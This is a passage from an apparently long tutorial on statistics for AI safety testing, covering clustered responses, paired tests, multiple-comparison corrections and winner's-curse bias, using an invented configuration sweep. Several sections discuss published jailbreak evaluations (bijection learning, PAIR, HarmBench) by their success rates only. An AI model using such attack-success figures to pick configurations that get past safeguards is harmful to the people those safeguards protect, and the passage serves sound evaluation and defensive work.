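With five responses and a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 1,000/3.4 ≈ 294 independent ones. Wilson's interval with *n* = 294 is 0.9% to 4.3%, nearly twice as wide as before. This substitution is a heuristic, as Kaur says, but it is much better than ignoring the correlation.

The team can estimate ρ from its data instead of guessing. Suppose the 20 failures came from seven requests, which failed 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. The team calculates a failure rate for each of the 200 requests (100%, 80%, 60% and so on, then 193 zeros), takes the standard deviation of those rates and divides it by √200. This gives a standard error of 0.81 percentage points, compared with 0.44 if the team treats the 1,000 responses as independent. Dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by the square of 0.81 points gives an effective sample size of about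 295, which implies a ρ of about 0.6.

Miller gives a more general formula for clusters of unequal size, which adds the products of every pair of deviations within the same cluster to the ordinary variance. Clusters can also contain different requests, such as several questions about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test built that way, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A safety team that writes 200 requests from 20 templates has the same problem and should treat each template as a cluster.

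Published values of ρ suggest that 0.6 is not pessimistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a code benchmark. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 scenarios, calculates that treating its 6,750 runs as independent would make its standard errors about 5.5 times too small. The runs used temperature 0 and hardly varied, so 30 runs of a scenario gave little more information than one.

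Repeated ratings from a judge are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer from language models. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. The effective number of repeats per request can't exceed 1/ρ, however many a tester collects. With a ρ of 0.6, the team's 200 requests can provide the equivalent of at most 333 independent responses.

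Correcting for correlation within prompts sometimes makes little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses people's votes between chatbots. Hardly any prompt appears twice in its data, and the correction left the standard errors practically unchanged.

The correction matters most for small agent tests. The AI Security Institute found 4 attacks in 49 runs when the scope was spelled out. It used ten scenarios and ran each up to five times. Treating the runs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 3% to 19%. If runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the interval would be about 2% to 32%.

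A report that counts only prompts can leave out how often individual responses fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a model card in which 4 of 328 prompts failed, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The developer collected five responses to each prompt but didn't publish the number of unsafe responses, so readers can't calculate the one-shot rate. In one flagged case, about half of the responses failed.

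### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and checking how much the result changes. For the team's sweep, the procedure is:

1. Draw 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all five responses to each drawn request, and include them again each time the request appears.
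3. Calculate the failure rate of this new dataset.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Report the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For the seven failing requests above, this gives an interval of about 0.6% to 3.8%. The team must draw whole requests, because drawing single responses from the pool of 1,000 would treat them as independent and produce an interval close to the original 1.3% to 3.1%.

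The bootstrap works for almost any statistic, including an any-of-*k* rate or the ratio of two rates. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average. It is also unreliable in small tests, where Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often. The bootstrap only resamples the observed results, so seven failing requests provide little data for an interval, and with no failures the interval is 0% to 0%, as it is with the textbook formula.

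### Two configurations on the same requests

The team now wants to know whether turning reasoning on reduces failures with the old prompt at temperature 1.0. For simplicity, it uses only the first response to each request. Of the 200 requests, 16 fail with reasoning off (A) and 6 fail with reasoning on (B). Five requests fail under both.

| | B fails | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 5 | 11 |
| A safe | 1 | 183 |

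The separate Wilson intervals are 5.0% to 12.6% for A and 1.4% to 6.4% for B. They overlap, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the difference could easily be chance, for two reasons.

First, two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because A's true rate is unlikely to be near the bottom of its interval while B's is near the top of its own. Even if A and B had used different requests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.3 points. The interval for the 5-point difference would then be about 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes zero.

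Second, A and B used the same requests. Of these, 5 failed under both configurations and 183 failed under neither, so only the other 12 provide evidence about which configuration is worse. If the configurations were equally risky, each of those 12 would be as likely to fail under A alone as under B alone, like a coin toss. The chance of 11 or more heads in 12 tosses is 13/4,096, or 0.3%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a *p*-value of about 0.006. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

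The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the configurations were equally risky. It isn't the probability that they are equally risky, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. To estimate it, the team can score each request +1 if only A failed, −1 if only B failed and 0 otherwise. The average is 5 points with a standard error of 1.7, which gives an interval of 1.7 to 8.3 points.

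Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.49 here. A reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the separate ones as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

Without the correlation, outside readers have to fall back on the unpaired calculation, which usually overstates the uncertainty.

To use all five responses, the team calculates each request's failure rate under A and under B, subtracts one from the other, and analyzes the 200 differences. McNemar's test on 1,000 pairs of responses would again ignore the clustering of responses by request. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains, for repeated coding tasks, that the design effect also applies to the differences, but ρ is now the share of their variance that lies between tasks.

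With only a few dozen requests, the interval for the average difference is too narrow. In simulated paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried missed the true value much too often in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model of the pairs, or a simpler version that ignores the pairing. The simpler version gives a probability of about 98% that A's true failure rate is higher than B's, which is closer to what most people think a *p*-value means.

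The *p*-value of 0.006 is valid for one comparison that the team chose in advance. If the team tests many pairs of configurations and picks out the most striking result, the *p*-value needs to be corrected.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

The same result can sound modest or dramatic depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. In the paired example, turning reasoning on reduced the failure rate from 8% to 3%. The absolute difference is 5 percentage points, while the ratio shows that the model failed 2.7 times as often with reasoning off as with it on.

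The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of safe responses, 16/184 for A and 6/194 for B. Dividing A's odds by B's gives an odds ratio of 2.8.

| Failure rates | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Failures avoided per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 30 points | 2.0 | 3.5 | 300 |
| 8% and 4% | 4 points | 2.0 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.1 points | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

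All three rows support the headline "failures cut in half", but the second configuration avoids 300 failures per 1,000 requests in the first row and only one in the last. A low base rate also makes the ratio unstable. If one configuration fails twice in 1,000 independent responses and another fails once, the ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 22. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, with an interval of roughly ±0.3 points, which clearly shows that the test found very little.

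The difference can make an important improvement look negligible. Halving a rate of 0.2% lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, but may be well worth doing if the failures are severe. The best solution is to report both rates with their counts, give the difference with its interval, and add the ratio if there are enough failures to estimate it. For the team's paired result, the interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 5.3, so the "2.7 times" is quite uncertain even though the difference is clearly not zero.

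Odds ratios are harder to interpret, but counting safe responses instead of failures simply inverts them, here from 2.8 to 1/2.8. The same switch changes the ratio of the two rates from 2.7 to 0.95, which makes the configurations sound almost identical. Another advantage of odds ratios is that common statistical models produce them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, reports them for effects on accuracy and consistency in tests that include a safety benchmark.

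Many readers mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. The two are close when failures are rare, but in the first row of the table the odds ratio is 3.5 and the ratio of rates is 2.

An odds ratio from a model with a separate term for each request may also be much larger than one calculated from the overall rates. The per-request ratio describes how the odds change for a given request. In the paired data, its standard estimate uses only the 12 requests on which A and B disagreed and gives 11/1 = 11, compared with 2.8 from the totals. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who applied the 11 to A's overall rate of 8% would predict 0.8% for B, when the team measured 3%.

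### A fixed set of requests or a wider population

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name the two targets from the previous section in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy covers all the questions that could have been in it. The publication deals with capability tests, but the distinction applies equally to failure rates.

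For the team's 20 failures in 1,000, the choice of target changes the interval by a factor of nearly three:

| Method | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 requests only | 0.28 points | ±0.6 points |
| All 1,000 responses treated as independent | 0.44 points | ±0.9 points |
| Any similar requests | 0.81 points | ±1.6 points |

Only the third row includes the luck of which 200 requests the team happened to write. Treating the responses as independent gives an answer between the other two rows, which is right for neither target. (The first row is a little too small, because the calculation assumes that the 193 requests with no failures in five tries can never fail.)

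A team checking whether an update has broken anything on its standard test set needs the first row. A release reviewer who wants to know how the model will treat users' requests needs the third, which still assumes that the test requests resemble a random sample of users' requests. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

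Keller and colleagues then compare ways of calculating the intervals, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Their preferred method is a generalized linear mixed model. For the team's sweep, a simple version would be

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = baseline + effect of the configuration + effect of the request,

where *p* is the probability that a response fails. The model estimates the configuration effects directly. It assumes that the request effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates how wide the curve is.

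On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but their intervals differed in width. A simple average over questions gave the widest intervals. Running more trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further because it estimates question difficulty from every evaluated model's results and makes more assumptions.

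The statistical model also provides information that an average does not. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, word problems about simple tables, results were fairly consistent for each question but varied a lot between questions. On the other, which asked whether arguments were valid, repeated answers to the same question varied more. In a safety test, the first pattern would suggest fixing failures on a few requests, while the second would suggest that almost any request could produce a failure.

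### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for modelling the whole dataset as a hierarchy, with repeated responses inside questions, questions inside topics, and topics inside broader domains. A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together and uses data from other groups to inform each group's estimate, which statisticians call partial pooling.

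Suppose the team adds a new category with only 10 requests, collects one response to each, and finds 3 failures. Alone, the category has a failure rate of 30%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. If the other categories suggest that rates are usually near 8%, and the statistical model gives that expectation the same weight as 20 responses, the pooled estimate is (1.6 + 3)/30, or 15%. With 1,000 responses in the category, pooling would hardly change the estimate.

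Partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average, makes the estimates more accurate overall when the groups are similar. In a safety test, it can also hide a small category in which the model is unusually dangerous, so a team that uses it should print the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

Luettgau and colleagues criticise Miller's methods for relying on large samples, and say that their approach can work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They also object to averaging scores before comparing them, because this discards the variation between repeats. Both arguments are strong for agent tests in which a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

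One of their examples uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. The tested models passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most tasks, and a standard binomial model fitted these results badly. A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each task from a Beta distribution, scored better on a measure of how well it would predict new data. Safety results often follow a similar pattern, where many requests never fail and a few nearly always do. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several Beta distributions. In its main example, estimates from five trials per task stayed close to a reference based on 80.

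Another example is less convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate was about 66%, halfway between the two domains. These two figures differ mainly in how they weight the domains, though Luettgau and colleagues treat the higher one as an overestimate. The team faced the same choice of weights with its fraud and weapons requests. A team can weight domains equally without a hierarchical model.

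They also suggest concluding that two models differ if their intervals don't overlap, that the result is inconclusive if the intervals partly overlap, and that the models perform equally if one interval lies inside the other. The paired example shows that intervals can partly overlap even when the difference is clear. The rule for equality is worse. Wilson's interval for 2 failures in 100 independent responses (0.6% to 7.0%) contains the one for 20 in 1,000 (1.3% to 3.1%), yet the first true rate could easily be several points higher than the second. To claim that two configurations are equivalent, the team should decide in advance how large a difference it would ignore, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

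### Assumptions of the larger models

A Bayesian model needs a prior, which sets how plausible each value is before the data come in. In the HiBayES examples, the prior for the overall average on the log-odds scale is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts only about 2.5% of the probability on rates below 12%. This prior is reasonable for benchmark scores but poor for a model that fails on 2% of responses, where it would pull the estimate upwards in a small test. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis, which would expose the problem. They also argue that writing assumptions down lets others criticise them.

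The software can also fail. It estimates the model by drawing thousands of random samples in several separate chains. The analyst has to check that the chains agree and that the sampler reports few or no errors, which isn't necessary with a paired test.

Mixed models also assume a shape for the distribution of request effects, here a bell curve. In the team's 2.0% configuration, 193 of the 200 requests never failed in five tries. Those results can't distinguish a request that fails once in 50 attempts from one that fails once in a million, so the model's estimate of how failure rates vary among these requests depends on the assumed curve. NIST says that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, but seven failing requests provide very little data for those checks.

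The simple version of the model assumes that a configuration changes the log-odds by the same amount for every request. If a new system prompt improves answers about fraud but worsens answers about weapons, the interval around the single estimated effect can be far too narrow. The analyst can let the effect vary between requests, but this requires more data.

An example from outside safety testing shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared how often GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer made correct points about scientific papers. A paired analysis that averaged the points for each paper gave a *p*-value of 0.046, while a mixed model of the individual points gave one below 0.001. The researchers attribute the smaller *p*-value to the mixed model's greater statistical power, which may be right. But the model allowed only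 the overall level to vary between papers and assumed that the gap between reviewers was the same on every paper. If the gap varied, the smaller *p*-value would overstate the evidence for a difference.

For two configurations and a few hundred requests, the simple methods are usually enough. Readers can check a Wilson interval or McNemar's test from a handful of published counts, and the team has few choices it could adjust, even unconsciously, to get the result it wants. A hierarchical model is more useful when the data have several levels, some categories are very small, or configurations have different numbers of responses. In those cases, the team could fit the model as a second analysis and publish the simple result beside it. If the two disagree about whether one configuration is safer, the team should find out which assumption causes the disagreement before relying on either.

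## Summarising many configurations

The team could publish the whole table of eight failure rates with their intervals, but a release reviewer will probably ask for a single number, and the right number depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

| Question | Summary | Invented sweep |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the product fail as shipped? | Rate at the deployed configuration | 7.0% |
| How often does it fail across all customers? | Mean weighted by expected use | 5.2% |
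| How bad is the worst choice of settings? | Rate at the worst configuration | 8.0% |
| How much do the settings matter? | Spread | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| How many requests can an adversary get answered by trying every configuration? | Union coverage | Somewhere from 8% to 100% |

The first row assumes that the company ships the new prompt at temperature 1.0 with reasoning off. The second assumes that 40% of harmful requests come from customers who have turned reasoning on, which gives 0.6 × 7.0% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 5.2%. The weights must be shares of harmful requests, not of all traffic, because people who misuse the product may choose different settings from other users. The plain average of the eight rates, 4.9%, assumes that users pick one of the eight configurations at random each time, which none of the company's users do.

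The worst configuration an adversary can reach depends on which settings they can change. The 8.0% failure rate comes from a configuration with the old system prompt. An adversary who can set the temperature and the reasoning but not the system prompt can reach only four configurations, and the worst of those fails 7.0% of the time.

The team has to count union coverage from the results for each request, because the table of rates only narrows it to between 8% and 100%. The 80 unsafe responses under the worst configuration come from at least 16 of the 200 requests, so coverage is at least 8%. It could be as high as 100% because the whole sweep contains 389 unsafe responses, enough for every request to have failed at least once.

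### Best, mean and union in a grid of 36

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers on adversarial testing tell defenders too little when they publish one success rate per attack. An attack has settings of its own, and papers tend to report the configuration that worked best. Maple and colleagues propose two additional measures. One is union coverage. The other is the variant sensitivity measure (VSM), which compares the best configuration with the average one:

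VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

"Best" here means best for the attacker. The measure is 0 if every configuration does equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. For the team's sweep it is (8.0 − 4.9)/8.0, or about 0.39.

In their larger test, Maple and colleagues tried six values for each of two settings of an attack called bijection learning, giving 36 configurations. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to three small open models once under each configuration.

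| Model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

They conclude that the 81% overstates typical performance by a factor of five. But the mean depends on which configurations the researchers included in the grid. On Mistral-7B, the six configurations that share one value of the first setting average 65.7%, while the other 30 average 6.0%. If the researchers had fixed the first setting at that value and varied only the other one, the highest rate would still be 81%, but the VSM would be 0.19. On each of the other two models, 24 of the 36 configurations produced no failures, and leaving those out would lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59 on one model and from 0.84 to 0.52 on the other.

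The same thing happens in their smaller test, of an attack called PAIR. On Mistral-7B, the VSM is 0.425 across all nine configurations (three templates, each run for one, two or three rounds), but 0.14 across the three configurations with three rounds. An attacker who can run three rounds has little reason to stop after one, so it isn't obvious why the shorter runs should count towards "typical" performance.

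Maple and colleagues rightly ask authors to state the distribution of configurations behind a mean. However, their own means give every configuration equal weight, and no attacker who had seen the grid would use it that way. The VSM also doesn't show how high the rates are. In one of their examples, an attack with a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 looks stronger than one with a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2, but their mean rates are 16% and 40%. The VSM adds no information to the best rate and the mean, so a report might as well give those two and list the grid.

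Union coverage rises with the number of attempts, even if the configurations are all alike. A test that tries 36 configurations once each makes 36 attempts at every request. To find out whether the variety of configurations matters, an evaluator needs a baseline of 36 responses to each request under one configuration, preferably the best one. If the any-of-36 rate for this baseline is also close to 100%, the other 35 configurations have added almost nothing.

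The paper doesn't include such a baseline. It has one response per request in each configuration, so the gap between 81% and 100% on Mistral-7B could arise because different configurations succeed on different requests, as Maple and colleagues believe, or just because each request was tried more than once.

In their PAIR results with one round on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would reach 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 48.9%. If the templates had succeeded on entirely different requests, the union would have been 60%. In all six comparisons of this kind, the union is slightly below the figure for independent attempts. This isn't conclusive, because some requests are easier than others, and repeating one template might have done worse than 48%. Still, the results are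 only weak evidence that different templates work on different requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 repeats per configuration, which is the kind of data that would settle the question. They also point out that the success rate of the single best option generally grows with the number of options, as union coverage does. Both figures should therefore be reported with the number of configurations and the number of responses.

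Union coverage is still the right summary for a defender worried about a persistent adversary, because the harm to the victim is the same whether the 36th attempt worked through repetition or variety. The baseline matters for deciding what to do next. If repetition explains the result, the team should test each request more often, and if variety does, it should test more configurations. Maple and colleagues are also right that readers can't work out union coverage from published rates, because papers rarely show which requests failed under which configuration.

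### Choosing a winner from noisy rates

Suppose 36 configurations all have a true failure rate of 5%, and a team tests each on 100 independent requests. The highest observed rate will be about 10% on average. The lowest will be 1% in just over half of such sweeps and 0% in about a fifth.

If the team then announces that "our safest setting fails on 1% of requests", the figure is too low by a factor of five, even though each measurement was done correctly. The team picked that configuration for its low result, which was partly due to luck that won't repeat on new requests. For the same reason, the worst configuration's observed rate is too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 1,000 requests per configuration, the lowest and highest observed rates would be about 3.6% and 6.5%, so larger tests reduce the problem but don't remove it.

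These identical configurations would also look interesting on both measures above. The VSM would be about 0.5, and union coverage would be 84% if the team used the same 100 requests throughout and each request had a 5% chance of failing on each run.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 leaderboards for capability tests. They ranked the models on a random half of the tasks, rescored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times for each leaderboard. The top model's two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average, and the second model's by 1.43. Inflation is smaller on full leaderboards, which have twice as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025, 7 were improvements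 of less than 0.9 points. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested whether noise alone predicts the size of the effect. The study used between 8 and 256 items to select the best of several rewritten prompts, then measured the real improvement on held-out items from a set of 600. The gains shrank by about as much as a simple model of noise predicted.

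In the team's sweep, the four configurations with reasoning on have failure rates from 2.0% to 3.0%. If all four had the same true rate on these 200 requests, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 0.3 points below that true rate by chance. Choosing the 2.0% configuration is still reasonable, since nothing in the data favours another one, but the team shouldn't promise a 2.0% failure rate.

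### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of requests and report its failure rate on another. The team could split its 200 requests in half before looking at any results. Splitting them makes the choice less reliable and the final interval about 1.4 times as wide. It is better to write 200 new requests and run only the chosen configuration on them. With five responses per request, this takes 1,000 responses, an eighth of the number in the sweep.

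Collecting new responses to the old requests is an easier but partial fix. It removes the effect of luck in the individual responses, but the chosen configuration may also have won because it happens to suit these 200 requests, and that advantage would remain.

If the team splits its data only once, the answer depends on which requests fall in which half. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, deal with this by splitting the data many times. Their method, SIREN, starts from a fixed shortlist of configurations and a pool of items that nobody used to create the shortlist. In each split, it scores the shortlist on one part, uses the scores to weight the configurations, and evaluates the weighted shortlist on the other part. The average over all splits estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing and then deploying performs on new data.

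The weighting matters to a team that wants to deploy a single configuration. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues weighted each configuration in proportion to exp(score), so one that scores 10 percentage points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The estimate is then close to a plain average over the shortlist. Their proofs require a smooth weighting rule like this one and don't directly cover picking the single best configuration.

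When new requests are out of the question, the team can estimate the bias from the data it has. Xu and colleagues use a variant of the bootstrap that draws fewer requests than the test contains. For the team's 200 requests, their default is 117:

1. Draw 117 requests at random, with replacement, and keep their results under all eight configurations.
2. Find the configuration with the lowest failure rate in this draw.
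3. Subtract that rate from the same configuration's rate on all 200 requests.
4. Repeat several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(117/200), because a draw of 117 is noisier than the full test, and add the result to the reported rate.

On the 14 leaderboards, this correction reduced the average error for the top model from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Xu and colleagues warn that it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. A fresh test is more convincing because the reader doesn't have to trust a correction.

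Selection can affect a single prompt too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) begin a study of adversarial prompts by observing that a prompt from an attack with a published success rate of 80% worked in only 5 of 10 repeats. The two figures aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't show that the 80% was inflated. The 80% is the attack's rate on a closed model, while the 5 of 10 comes from sending one prompt repeatedly to a different, open model. An attack could find a working prompt for 80% of requests even if each of those prompts worked only half the time. Ten repeats are also very few, so the Wilson interval is wide, from 24% to 76%.

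The anecdote reflects a real selection effect, because a search that keeps any prompt that succeeds once will keep some that were merely lucky. Monteuuis and colleagues also ran controlled tests with 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. Requiring all 10 evaluations of a prompt to be successful, rather than relying on a single evaluation, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. They treat the drop as evidence that one-shot rates are inflated. However, an all-of-10 rate can't be higher than a one-shot rate, so some drop was inevitable unless the verdicts were perfectly consistent. The drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to 0, which means that it came from inconsistent verdicts by the judge. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper mentions both a 10-prompt evaluation set and 1,000 prompts.

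### Testing many pairs

Picking the most striking of many pairs has the same flaw as picking the lowest rate. The eight configurations form 28 pairs, and if the team tests them all at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, some will probably look different by chance.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 adversarial prompts to seven open models, once each. The models' failure rates ranged from 17.2% to 62.0%, and differed significantly in 14 of the 21 pairs of models. Niloy and Rahaman state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons because the study was exploratory.

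With 21 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^21, or 66%. The 21 pairs come from the same seven models, so their tests are not independent and the actual chance is lower, but still over 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here a pair counts as different only if *p* is below 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. This keeps the chance of making any false claim of a difference at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

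Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/21, the second with 0.05/20, the third with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The only good reason to prefer Bonferroni is that readers can apply it in their heads.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all claims made. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05/21. The pair with that *p*-value and all pairs before it count as different.

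A standard test of two proportions, applied to the published failure rates, reproduces the study's 14 significant pairs and shows what each correction would do:

| Method | Pairs declared different, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 14 |
| Bonferroni | 9 |
| Holm | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 13 |

Holm's method finds significant differences in nine pairs. The tenth has a *p*-value of 0.0046, just above the limit of 0.0042. Benjamini–Hochberg finds thirteen, and the fourteenth has a *p*-value of 0.041 against a limit of 0.033. The six pairs that include Mistral-7B, by far the least safe of the seven models, are clearly significant under every method. These tests are unpaired because a paired test needs the result for each prompt.

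No statistical correction can make these comparisons valid if the judge is wrong. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated their main judge against human labels. Under that judge, Llama-3.1-8B has a failure rate of 18.4%, the second-lowest of the seven, but under a second judge based on fixed rules its rate is 40.8%, the highest. They trace much of that gap to defects in the second judge. They also chose which labels count as harmful after seeing the main judge's results, and no adjustment to the *p*-values accounts for that choice.

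The correction should cover every comparison the team made, including any it leaves out of the report. In an example from *evalci*, nine models are ranked on a capability test, and only the eight gaps between neighbours are of interest. Because ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons, the software corrects for all 36, and three of the eight gaps are no longer significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends declaring the set of comparisons before seeing any *p*-values, so that the team can't shrink it afterwards to keep a favoured result significant.

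Testing a small set of comparisons also requires fewer items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons requires about 2.1 times as many items as a single comparison. By the same formula, the team would need twice as many for all 28 pairs but only 1.3 times as many for the three comparisons it wanted to make, one each for the prompt, the temperature and reasoning.

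Pairing is still needed when a correction is applied. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends using both, and fits one statistical model to all the systems at once, with a separate term for each question. For two systems, this gives the same result as Miller's paired method.

Two models' rates may still differ even if the difference is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. *CADEngBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, compared all 28 pairs of eight models using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. On its hardest level, which had fewer usable results, no pair differed significantly after correction. The paper rightly describes this as insufficient evidence of a difference and doesn't claim that the models behave alike.

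The choice of method depends on how much harm a false claim would do. If the team will tell customers that one configuration is safer than another, it should use Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of leads that somebody will follow up. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used it for 36 comparisons between models on accounting tasks, and 34 remained significant. At a false discovery rate of 5%, a reader should expect no more than about two of the 34 to be false, which is tolerable in a ranking.

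A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and neither does a table of rates with intervals presented without claims about which rates differ. A team screening for regressions may also prefer uncorrected tests, because a correction makes it easier to miss a real increase in failures. The team can then rerun every flagged configuration on new requests, which exposes most of the false alarms.

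A release rule that every configuration must pass needs no correction either. Suppose the company ships only if the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is below 10% under all eight configurations. An unsafe configuration would have to pass its own test by chance, and requiring the other seven to pass can only make a wrong approval less likely. If the company can instead ship whichever configuration passes, each additional configuration adds another chance of a wrong approval, and the team has to correct for all eight.

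## Comparing configurations that differ in several settings

The invented team based its claim that the new prompt cut failures from 8% to 2% on two measurements that also differ in temperature and reasoning. Because all three settings changed together, they are confounded, meaning that those two measurements alone are not enough to separate their effects. But the team ran all eight combinations, so it can use its own table to work out how much of the 6.0-point drop came from the prompt.

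### Splitting the drop between three settings

The prompt's share depends on when it changes. If the team changes the prompt first, failures fall from 80 to 70 per 1,000 responses, or 1.0 point. If it lowers the temperature and turns reasoning on first, only 24 failures are left for the new prompt to work on, and it reduces them to 20, or 0.4 points. The three changes can happen in six orders:

| Order of the changes | Prompt | Temperature | Reasoning |
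|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, temperature, reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Prompt, reasoning, temperature | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Temperature, prompt, reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Temperature, reasoning, prompt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Reasoning, prompt, temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning, temperature, prompt | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.52 | 4.77 |

The contributions add up to 6.0 points in every order, so no order is more correct than another. The averages in the last row are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. By these averages, the prompt accounts for about 12% of the drop and reasoning for about 79%. Reasoning accounts for at least 4.5 of the 6.0 points in any order, so the team's announcement credited the wrong setting.

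Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit among settings, but they are rarely the right numbers for making a decision. A company would gain 0.4 points from the new prompt if it already uses reasoning and the lower temperature, and 1.0 if it uses neither, but no company would gain 0.72, the prompt's Shapley value. Calculating Shapley values also requires a result for every combination of settings.

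The analysis so far ignores sampling error in the eight measured rates. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the prompt's Shapley value runs from about −0.3 to 1.7 points, so even the full grid doesn't show that the new prompt prevents any failures. The interval for reasoning is 3.8 to 5.8 points, so the grid does show that reasoning prevents some. Pairing the results by request might narrow both intervals.

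### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a setting is the change it produces, averaged over all combinations of the other settings. The new prompt lowers the failure rate by 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 points in the four combinations of temperature and reasoning, so its main effect is a reduction of about 0.73 points. This is close to the Shapley value, which averages the same four reductions but gives more weight to the cases where the prompt changes first or last.

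The prompt removes 1.0 point with reasoning off and about half as much with reasoning on. Since its effect depends on another setting, this looks like a clear interaction, but the last column of this table makes it look quite different:

| Temperature and reasoning | Old prompt | New prompt | Reduction in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
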